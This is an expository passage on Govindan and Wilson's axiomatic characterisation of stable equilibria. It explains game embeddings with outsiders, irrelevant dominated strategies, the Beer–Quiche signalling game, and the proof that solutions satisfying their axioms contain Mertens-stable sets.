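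The more debatable part of the theorem is the "strong" condition, which requires a good equilibrium for every sequence of trembles and so already assumes much of the robustness that the theorem establishes. Govindan and Wilson (2025) require only that each selected set contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, and compensate with stronger assumptions about which additions to a game are irrelevant.

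## Projecting from a larger game to the game it contains

The option to commit to $x(\delta)$ gave an existing player a new plan. Govindan and Wilson (*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, 2012) also allow new players. They require that the larger game's solutions project to the original game's solutions, provided that the original players' strategies and expected payoffs stay the same whatever the new players do. Mertens (*The small worlds axiom for stable equilibria*, 1992) had already studied a similar requirement. The motivation is that any game we write down leaves out most of the world, and what we leave out shouldn't matter if it doesn't affect the players' problem.

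### Insiders and outsiders

Call the original players insiders and the new ones outsiders. Let $\Sigma_n$ be insider $n$'s mixed strategies in the original game $G$, let $\bar\Sigma_n$ be the same player's mixed strategies in the larger game $\bar G$, and let $\bar\Sigma_O$ be the outsiders' strategy profiles. An embedding has a map for each insider,

$$f_n:\bar\Sigma_n\times\bar\Sigma_O\to\Sigma_n,$$

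which translates what $n$ does in the larger game into a strategy of the original one. It is multilinear, meaning linear in each player's mixed strategy while the others' stay fixed. The maps must satisfy two conditions:

1. For every profile $\bar\sigma_O$ of the outsiders, $f_n(\cdot,\bar\sigma_O)$ is surjective, so $n$ can still produce every strategy in $\Sigma_n$.
2. The insiders' payoffs are those of the original game after translation, $\bar G_n(\bar\sigma)=G_n(f(\bar\sigma))$.

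The outsiders' own payoffs can depend on anything.

For an example, recall van Damme's game in which player 1 stays out, for 2 each, or enters. The payoffs after entry are:

| After entry | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

The larger game adds an outsider, who always gets 0, and gives player 1 a third opening move, Delegate, which lets the outsider choose between t and b. Player 2 can't tell whether player 1 entered or delegated. If the outsider would choose t with probability 0.7, $f_1$ translates Delegate into "enter, then t" with probability 0.7 and "enter, then b" with probability 0.3. The translation leaves player 1's old plans and all of player 2's plans unchanged.

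Every embedding has such a set of original plans that the outsiders can't affect. Suppose the outsiders play every pure strategy with positive probability. Because $f_n$ is linear in $n$'s strategy and reaches every corner of $\Sigma_n$, each corner is the translation of some pure strategy of $n$. That translation is an average over the outsiders' pure choices, and an average can equal a corner only if every term in it does. So this pure strategy translates into the same original plan whatever the outsiders do.

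If two insiders could both delegate to the same outsider, who tosses one coin for both of them, their moves would be correlated, and in general no pair of separate strategies in the original game would give the same payoffs. Because the payoff condition must also hold for mixed strategies, it excludes such arrangements wherever the correlation would affect an insider's payoff.

### Why Nash equilibria project

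Let $\bar\sigma$ be a Nash equilibrium of the larger game and let $\sigma=f(\bar\sigma)$. Suppose insider $n$ considers switching to $\tau_n$ in the original game. By surjectivity, $n$ has some $\bar\tau_n$ in the larger game with $f_n(\bar\tau_n,\bar\sigma_O)=\tau_n$. The other insiders' translations don't depend on what $n$ does, so

$$G_n(\tau_n,\sigma_{-n})=\bar G_n(\bar\tau_n,\bar\sigma_{-n})\le\bar G_n(\bar\sigma)=G_n(\sigma).$$

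The switch doesn't help, so $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium of $G$. A quasi-perfect equilibrium of any tree for the larger game is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium of its normal form, so it projects to a Nash equilibrium of $G$ too.

The proof uses both conditions. Suppose a lone player can choose T for a payoff of 1 or B for 0, and the larger game adds an outsider who is indifferent between the outcomes and can turn T into B. If the outsider does this, the player gets B whatever they choose, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game. It projects to B, which is not an equilibrium of the one-player game. If we instead keep surjectivity but add a bonus of 2 for choosing B in the larger game, the projection fails because the player now prefers B.

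### The image need not be quasi-perfect

In the game with Delegate, consider the profile in which player 1 stays out, the outsider would choose b, and player 2 would choose r. Let player 1 tremble to Delegate with probability 0.01 and to Enter with probability 0.0001, and let every other tremble have probability 0.01. When player 2 gets the move, b is being played with probability about 0.98, so r is worth about 1.96 to player 2 and l is worth 1. Player 1 gets 2 by staying out and about 1.02 by entering and choosing t. The outsider is indifferent. If we replace 0.01 with $\varepsilon$ and 0.0001 with $\varepsilon^2$, the same choices remain optimal as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so the profile is quasi-perfect.

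This equilibrium of the larger game projects to the one in which player 1 stays out because player 2 would choose r. The projected equilibrium isn't quasi-perfect in the original tree, where player 2 has to expect t. The larger tree still contains player 1's choice between t and b, and player 1 still plans t there. But player 2 can now also explain being asked to move by supposing that someone with no stake in the outcome picked b.

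The projection guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. A theory of solutions can still use quasi-perfection by requiring each solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every game that embeds the original. In this example, a set of equilibria in which player 1 stays out contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium in the larger tree but not in the original one, so it does not meet the requirement.

### Adding a strategy nobody would use

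Embeddings in the 2012 sense only add plans that amount to old ones. It is tempting to go further and ignore new plans that a player would never want to use. Kohlberg and Mertens had a short example of why this is dangerous. Player 1 has one strategy, Top, and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Now add a second row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Added** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

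The new row is strictly worse for player 1, so the Nash equilibria are still those in which player 1 plays Top and player 2 plays any strategy. But Left now weakly dominates Right, so only Left is admissible. If the new row had payoffs (1,0) and (1,1) instead, only Right would be admissible. A solution concept that always selects admissible equilibria therefore can't give the one-row game the same solution as both larger games.

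In their 2025 paper, Govindan and Wilson attribute the problem to player 2's beliefs. Player 2 is indifferent in the one-row game, and doubts about player 1 cannot change that. In the larger game, even the slightest suspicion that player 1 might use the new row determines player 2's choice. A new row paying (1,2) and (1,2) would not cause this problem, because player 2 would see it as another copy of Top.

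They impose two conditions on added weakly dominated strategies. The larger game must have the same Nash equilibria as the original. And there must be a multilinear map $f$ from the larger game's profiles to the original's, leaving original profiles unchanged, such that for every $\bar\sigma$ near the original profiles and all original strategies $\sigma_n$ and $\tau_n$, the two payoff differences

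$$\bar G_n(\sigma_n,\bar\sigma_{-n})-\bar G_n(\tau_n,\bar\sigma_{-n})\quad\text{and}\quad G_n(\sigma_n,f_{-n}(\bar\sigma))-G_n(\tau_n,f_{-n}(\bar\sigma))$$

have the same sign or are both zero.

The map takes any small doubt that $n$ might have in the larger game to a doubt in the original game under which $n$ ranks the old strategies the same way. This only needs to hold near the original profiles, because trembles away from them stay nearby. Strategies that meet both conditions are "strongly irrelevant", and those that meet only the first are "weakly irrelevant".

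The Kohlberg–Mertens row meets the first condition and fails the second, but a different row can do the reverse. Suppose Top pays (1,2) against Left and (1,1) against Right, so the only equilibrium of the one-row game is Top with Left. A new row that pays (0,0) against Left and (1,1) against Right is weakly dominated, and if it is improbable enough, player 2 still prefers Left, as the dictionary requires. But the larger game also has an equilibrium in which player 1 uses the new row and player 2 chooses Right. Against Right, player 1 gets 1 from either row, and against the new row, player 2 gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left. Translating the new row back into Top gives Top with Right, which isn't an equilibrium of the original game.

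With two players, the dictionary condition generally forces the new strategy to look like an old one to the opponent. For example, we can add a third row paying (1,2) and (1,0) to a game that pays (4,2) and (0,0) in its first row and (0,0) and (2,4) in its second. A mixture of the first two rows is better for player 1 than the new row, and player 2 ranks the columns against the new row as against the first. Under weak irrelevance alone, player 2's payoffs in the third row could be anything.

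### Beer, quiche and a bad lottery

With three players the condition allows more, and it is enough to settle the famous Beer–Quiche game from Cho and Kreps (1987). *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* studied how far one can restrict what a player believes after an unexpected message. In the game, a Sender is Weak with probability 0.1 and Strong with probability 0.9, and has beer or quiche for breakfast. The Receiver sees the breakfast but not the type, then fights or retreats. The Sender gets 2 if the Receiver retreats and 1 more for having the preferred breakfast, which is quiche for Weak and beer for Strong. The Receiver wants to fight a Weak Sender and retreat from a Strong one.

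| | Receiver retreats | Receiver fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak, quiche** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Weak, beer** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Strong, quiche** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Strong, beer** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

In one set of equilibria, both types have beer. In the other, both have quiche, and the Receiver would fight a beer drinker with probability $\phi$ of at least one half, which deters Strong from choosing beer. The second outcome looks wrong because Weak gets 3 from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer, so if either type chose beer, it should be Strong.

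Quasi-perfection doesn't exclude the Quiche outcome. The two types choose at different information sets, so their trembles can have different probabilities. If Weak trembles to beer with probability 0.01 and Strong with probability 0.0001, the Receiver should think that a beer drinker is Weak with probability 0.92. Even proper equilibrium allows this outcome when a single player controls both types. If the Receiver fights beer drinkers, Weak's mistake lowers that player's expected payoff by $0.1\times3=0.3$ and Strong's lowers it by $0.9\times1=0.9$, so properness requires Weak's mistake to be more likely.

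Govindan and Wilson treat Weak, Strong and the Receiver as three players and give Weak an extra option, the lottery, which replaces both senders' choices with an even mixture of beer and quiche. Weak gets a small $\varepsilon$ less from the lottery than from mixing evenly itself. The Receiver sees the resulting breakfast and gets 0.1 on average from fighting and 0.9 from retreating, the same as if both types had mixed evenly.

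The lottery is strongly irrelevant. It is strictly dominated, so it adds no Nash equilibria. Strong's choice makes no difference if Weak picks the lottery, so unless Weak is certain to pick it, Strong ranks beer and quiche as in the original game. The Receiver faces the same problem as in a version of the original game where Weak and Strong tremble to the even mixture at the same rate.

Now draw the tree so that Weak first decides whether to have quiche and, if not, chooses between beer and the lottery. In a Quiche equilibrium, the lottery is better for Weak than beer by

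$$\tfrac12+\phi-\varepsilon,$$

which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\phi=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, quiche is worth 3, the lottery 1.4 and beer 0. Choosing beer directly is therefore a mistake at that information set, and its probability must become negligible compared with the lottery's.

Suppose Weak picks the lottery with probability 0.01 and beer with probability 0.0001, while Strong's trembles are negligible. The probability that the Sender is Weak and has beer is then $0.1\times(0.005+0.0001)=0.00051$, and the probability that the Sender is Strong and has beer is $0.9\times0.005=0.0045$. The Receiver therefore believes a beer drinker is Weak with probability about 0.10, and retreats. Strong can get 3 by having beer, so the Quiche outcome cannot be sustained. Trembles by Strong would only strengthen the Receiver's reason to retreat.

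The Beer outcome survives a similar challenge, though not with every plan for the Receiver. In a redrawn tree, Weak first decides whether to have beer and, if not, chooses between quiche and the lottery. If the Receiver always fights quiche eaters, quiche is worth 1 to Weak and the lottery 1.4. The lottery then becomes Weak's main mistake, so the Receiver retreats from quiche eaters and Weak deviates from beer. But if the Receiver fights quiche eaters with probability 0.55, beer is worth 2 to Weak, quiche 1.9 and the lottery 1.85. Weak can then tremble mostly to quiche, about nine times as often as Strong does, which leaves the Receiver indifferent and willing to mix.

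One could argue that letting Weak choose Strong's breakfast changes the situation. The option preserves everyone's ranking of the old strategies, but it also links Weak's mistakes to Strong's, and that link removes the Quiche outcome. Govindan and Wilson hold that a solution shouldn't depend on whether such an option exists. A reader who thinks the Receiver may hold any belief about the Sender's type after an unexpected beer will find the axiom too strong.

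### Outsiders who discipline beliefs

In a general tree, a dominated strategy can't take over other players' choices so innocently, because those choices may matter to the player who uses it. The general method brings in outsiders whose own game forces particular beliefs. One such game has this table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

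In equilibrium, the first outsider always plays Top. This requires the second outsider to play Left with probability between 1/3 and 2/3, because otherwise Middle or Bottom would give the first a payoff above 2. The second is willing to mix only if, after an unexpected departure from Top, it assigns probability 2/3 to Middle and 1/3 to Bottom.

Now connect this game to Beer–Quiche. If the first outsider plays Middle, Strong has beer regardless of Strong's own choice. If the first outsider plays Bottom, the same happens to Weak. The 2012 definition doesn't cover this connection, since Strong can no longer produce every strategy when the outsider plays Middle. The 2025 paper therefore uses a broader definition. In a strong embedding,

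1. whatever the insiders do, every Nash equilibrium among the outsiders lies in some face of their strategy space, which here means that the first outsider plays Top;
2. on that face, each $f_n$ is surjective;
3. on that face and near it, the insiders rank their strategies as they would rank the translations in the original game.

Nash equilibria still project by the earlier argument, because in equilibrium the outsiders are on the face, where insiders have all their options.

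The last step gives Weak a dominated option that Weak prefers to beer in a Quiche equilibrium. The option looks like Weak having beer to the Receiver and like Bottom to the second outsider. Weak's direct trembles to beer must again be negligible compared with the probability of this option. If the total probability of Bottom, from either source, is $t$, the second outsider's beliefs require Middle to have probability $2t$. A beer then comes from Strong with weight at least $0.9\times2t$ and from Weak with weight about $0.1\times t$. The Receiver retreats because the odds are at least 18 to 1 for Strong.

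Both additions are necessary. Without the dominated option, Weak could tremble directly to beer as often as we like. Weak's trembles to the dominated option would be unrelated to Strong's trembles if we left out the outsiders.

### The theorems of 2012 and 2025

A solution concept here is a refinement in the sense of the 2006 theorem, except that the sets it selects, called solutions, must also be connected. Govindan and Wilson, in *Axiomatic Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games with Generic Payoffs*, first characterised solutions of signalling games, where an axiom asking only for a sequential equilibrium was enough. The 2012 paper covers all two-player trees and asks for a quasi-perfect one. It makes three assumptions:

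- every equilibrium in a solution uses undominated strategies;
- every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium;
- whenever a larger game embeds a game in the 2012 sense, the larger game's solutions project to the solutions of the game it contains.

By the theorem, each solution of a two-player game with perfect recall and generic payoffs is an essential component of the set of the game's equilibria in undominated strategies, and is therefore a stable set as Mertens defined it in 1989.

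For any number of players, Govindan and Wilson drop the first assumption and use these axioms:

- Axiom B says that every solution of a tree's normal form contains a profile equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree.
- Axiom D\* says that adding strongly irrelevant dominated strategies doesn't change the solutions.
- Axiom I\* says that the solutions of a game are the projections of the solutions of any game that strongly embeds it.

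They prove that stability in Mertens's sense satisfies all three axioms. They also prove that if another solution concept satisfies the axioms, each of its solutions to a tree with generic payoffs contains a stable set. A connected solution of such a tree has only one outcome, so this must be the outcome of a stable set.

Showing that a solution contains a stable set is weaker than the 2012 conclusion that a solution is a stable set. Without admissibility, the 2012 argument also gives only the weaker conclusion. With two players, admissibility gives the stronger one because an equilibrium is admissible exactly when it is normal-form perfect, and stable sets are the connected components of the perfect equilibria. With three players, an admissible equilibrium may not be perfect, as the example with Safe and Risky showed, and adding admissibility to the 2025 axioms doesn't strengthen the result.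 Requiring solutions to be as small as possible would strengthen it, but Govindan and Wilson reject that assumption because it has no justification based on rational choice.

Govindan and Wilson also show that no axiom follows from the other two. Normal-form perfect equilibrium, for instance, satisfies D\* and I\* but selects some equilibria in stopping games that violate backward induction. These exact formulations may not be needed. Axiom B and the 2012 version of invariance alone don't rule out the Quiche outcome in the three-player version of the game, so something stronger is necessary, but Govindan and Wilson don't know whether a weaker pair of axioms would do.

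Dilmé's concept of sequentially stable outcomes, a recent rival, is not invariant to how a player's decision is represented. In one game, player 1 can take an outside option worth 2 to each player or play a coordination game that pays (3,1) if both choose the first action, (1,3) if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The outside option is sequentially stable if player 1 decides through a sequence of two-way choices, but not if player 1 makes the same decision as one three-way choice.

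### A failed fixed point becomes a game

The proof of the second part is by contradiction. Suppose a solution concept satisfies D\* and I\* but gives some generic tree a solution $\Sigma^*$ that contains no stable set. Govindan and Wilson build a larger game with a solution that projects to $\Sigma^*$, and show that this solution can't contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, so the concept violates Axiom B.

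They begin by restating stability in enabling strategies, the vectors that list how likely each player is to permit each of their last actions. Let $P$ be the set of all enabling profiles. A profile $p$ with no zeros represents a direction in which players might tremble. Pair it with an equilibrium $q$ and the relative probabilities $\lambda$ that fix the players' beliefs, where $q$ must be a best reply given those beliefs. The relative probabilities must also agree with $p$. If $a_n$ isn't a best reply, then for every last action $a_m$,

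$$\lambda(a_m,a_n)\;\ge\;\frac{p_m(a_m)}{p_m(a_m)+p_n(a_n)}.$$

The inequality means that an action that is not a best reply is at most as likely, relative to any other action, as the trembles towards $p$ would make it. If neither of two actions is a best reply, the inequality applies both ways, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in $p$.

Let $Q$ be the closure of the set of all such triples $(p,q,\lambda)$. For generic payoffs, $Q$ splits into finitely many pieces with the same dimension as $P$. A piece has Mertens's fixed-point property if every continuous function from it to $P$ sends some triple $(p,q,\lambda)$ to its own $p$. A set of equilibria is stable exactly when it consists of the equilibria $q$ in a piece with this property. Since $\Sigma^*$ contains no stable set, every piece with the property contains an equilibrium outside $\Sigma^*$. One can then construct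 a continuous function $F$ that does not send any triple with $q$ in $\Sigma^*$ to its own $p$.

The larger game turns $F$ into an incentive. One outsider, whom we can call the Leader, wants to choose $F(p,\lambda)$. Another, the Copier, chooses $p$ and gets 1 for matching the Leader and 0 otherwise. If the original players' behaviour were in $\Sigma^*$, and $p$ and $\lambda$ described their trembles correctly, the Leader and the Copier could both be satisfied only where $F(p,\lambda)=p$, and there is no such point. (Outsiders need finitely many pure strategies, so the proof divides these spaces into small cells, replaces $F$ with an approximation and adds a player who picks the right cell.)

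The construction has to make sure that $p$ and $\lambda$ do describe the trembles, and it uses three devices.

**Equal rates of trembling.** The players of the original game must tremble towards $p$ at the same rate, or the ratios between different players' mistakes would be wrong. So each of the $N$ original players has a partner among the outsiders, who can send a high or a low signal. A partner who sends high gets $N$. After a low signal, a guesser names one partner and gets 1 if that partner sent it. A partner who sends low gets 0 if named and $N+1$ otherwise. In equilibrium everyone sends high, which requires the guesser to name each partner with probability at least $1/(N+1)$. The guesser will mix only if all the partners are equally likely to have sent the low signal. When player $n$'s partner sends low, $p_n$ replaces player $n$'s choice, so all the original players tremble towards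 $p$ at the same rate.

An original player might still make other mistakes more often than the low signals produce $p$. To prevent this, each player $n$ first picks a plan $s_n$ and can then replace it with an inferior copy, labelled $(t,h)$, where $t$ is a plan and $h$ is an information set that $t$ allows. The copy pays $n$ the same as $t$, except that it pays $\varepsilon$ less at every endpoint after $h$. To the other players it looks like $p_n$, and it counts as a low signal from $n$'s partner.

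Suppose $s_n$ does more than $\varepsilon$ worse at $h$ than the best continuation, so it isn't an $\varepsilon$-best reply there. Let $t$ be the same plan with the mistake at $h$ corrected. Then $(t,h)$ is strictly better than $s_n$, and quasi-perfection makes going through with $s_n$ negligible compared with switching. Because the switch looks like a tremble towards $p$, any mistake that lowers the payoff by more than $\varepsilon$ gets almost all its probability from $p$.

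The penalty has to apply only after $h$. If play reaches $h$ with probability 0.001 and the mistake lowers the player's payoff by 1 there, the expected loss is 0.001. A penalty of $\varepsilon=0.1$ on the whole game would exceed this loss, so the player would keep the bad plan. If the penalty applies only after $h$, its expected value is 0.0001, so correcting the mistake is still worthwhile, however unlikely $h$ is.

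No Nash equilibrium uses these options, so they create no new equilibria and Axiom D\* applies. The option $(t,h)$ is penalized only if play reaches $h$, but using it counts as a low signal. If one player used such an option with positive probability, the guesser's equal odds would require low signals for all the other players too, and those signals produce trembles towards $p$. Since $p$ has no zeros, play would reach $h$ with positive probability and the player would incur the penalty.

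**Reporters.** For every ratio in $\lambda$ there is an outsider whose only job is to report it. If $q_m$ and $q_n$ are the true probabilities of the two actions, a report of $r$ pays

$$2r\,q_m+2(1-r)\,q_n-\big(r^2+(1-r)^2\big)(q_m+q_n),$$

which is largest at $r=q_m/(q_m+q_n)$. If the probabilities are 0.003 and 0.001, the best report is 0.75. Similar reporters compare endpoints.

This step of the proof requires quasi-perfect equilibrium because sequential equilibrium is too weak. When both probabilities go to zero, every report gives a payoff of zero in the limit, so a reporter in a sequential equilibrium could make any report. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, the report must be optimal while the probabilities are still positive, so the reporter must name 0.75, or the closest available number, as the probabilities shrink and in the limit.

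The outsiders who handle $F$ and the reports move first, and nobody observes their choices. The Leader wants to choose only points close to values of $F$, and Govindan and Wilson choose $F$ so that these points have no zeros. The Copier copies the Leader, so $p$ has no zeros either. By Axiom I\*, the game without the inferior copies has a solution that projects to $\Sigma^*$, and by Axiom D\*, so does the game with those copies.

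Suppose this solution contained a quasi-perfect equilibrium. Along its supporting sequence, let $\ell$ be the common rate of low signals, including those that the inferior copies cause. Player $n$'s enabling strategy, as everyone else experiences it, is

$$q_n=(1-\ell)\,\tilde q_n+\ell\,p_n,$$

where $\tilde q_n$ comes from $n$'s ordinary plans. If $a_n$ costs more than $\varepsilon$, then $\tilde q_n(a_n)$ is negligible compared with $\ell$. For example, let $\ell=0.01$, let $p$ give two costly actions of different players probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and let the direct mistakes have probability 0.00001. The actual probabilities are then about 0.00301 and 0.00101, and the first action's share is 0.749, close to the 0.75 that $p$ prescribes.

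In the limit, the triple $(p,q,\lambda)$ satisfies the conditions that define $Q$, except that actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best may have extra probability. For small enough $\varepsilon$, every such triple is close to one in $Q$ with an equilibrium in $\Sigma^*$, where $F(p,\lambda)$ is still bounded away from $p$. But the reports are nearly correct, the Leader chooses a point close to $F(p,\lambda)$, and the Copier matches the Leader. So $p$ and $F(p,\lambda)$ would be almost equal, which is impossible. The solution therefore contains no quasi-perfect equilibrium.

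### Essential components

Govindan and Wilson prove a parallel theorem about essential components, the connected sets of equilibria with nonzero index. The theorem replaces D\* and I\* with the stronger axioms D and I. Axiom D lets us add any weakly dominated strategies that leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, without a dictionary for beliefs. Axiom I requires insiders' preferences to match only on the outsiders' face, not near it. Essentiality satisfies B, D and I. For generic payoffs, any solution concept that satisfies these axioms selects only essential sets in the reduced normal form, which deletes only duplicate pure strategies.

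The stronger axioms apply to more pairs of games, but some of the equivalences they imply are odd. In the Beer–Quiche embedding, Axiom I would let us assign the Receiver arbitrary payoffs after an outsider forces Strong or Weak to have beer. The Receiver's problem on seeing a beer would then be unrelated to the original one. Axiom D treats the one-row game and its enlargement with (1,1) and (1,0) as equivalent. The enlarged game's only component includes Right, so essentiality allows a dominated strategy there.

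The two sets of axioms differ because essential components have to survive a wider class of perturbations than stable sets do. Essentiality also satisfies the weaker axioms, so by the first theorem every essential component of a generic game contains a stable set. But some stable sets lie in components with index zero. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because they regard admissibility as fundamental.

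### When payoffs are not generic

Both characterisations are limited to generic payoffs for a given tree, and Govindan and Wilson don't think small changes will remove this restriction. Their proof for stability depends on the pieces of $Q$ having the same dimension as $P$. In that case the fixed-point property is equivalent to Mertens's full definition, which he stated in terms of algebraic topology. In other games the dimensions usually differ, and Mertens's definition requires more than the fixed-point property. Govindan and Wilson say they don't yet understand what axiom would justify the extra requirement.

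One could instead use the fixed-point property itself as the definition. *Metastable Equilibria* does roughly this, deriving a refinement from robustness in every game that embeds the original. Metastable sets coincide with stable sets in generic trees, but they satisfy only weaker versions of Mertens's small worlds and decomposition properties, both of which Axiom I\* implies. Perhaps metastability and Axiom I\* together imply stability, in which case the theorem might extend to all games. Govindan and Wilson leave this open and say they aren't committed to stability; the right concept may lie between stability and metastability.

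Without genericity, a stable set can include equilibria with outcomes other than the backward-induction outcome, as an example from Mertens shows. In a game where players observe every earlier move, backward induction has player 1 end the game at once, for payoffs of (0,0). The game's only stable set is a whole component of admissible equilibria with a continuum of outcomes. This set contains the backward-induction equilibrium, as Axiom B requires.

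Govindan and Wilson call verifying that a set is stable "a forbidding task", even for generic trees, because it requires constructing the equilibria of all the perturbed games and checking the topology of the result. They suggest first deleting dominated strategies repeatedly, comparing equivalent trees, and considering what an unexpected move implies about the player's intentions. A few perturbations chosen for the application may then be enough to eliminate the remaining candidates.
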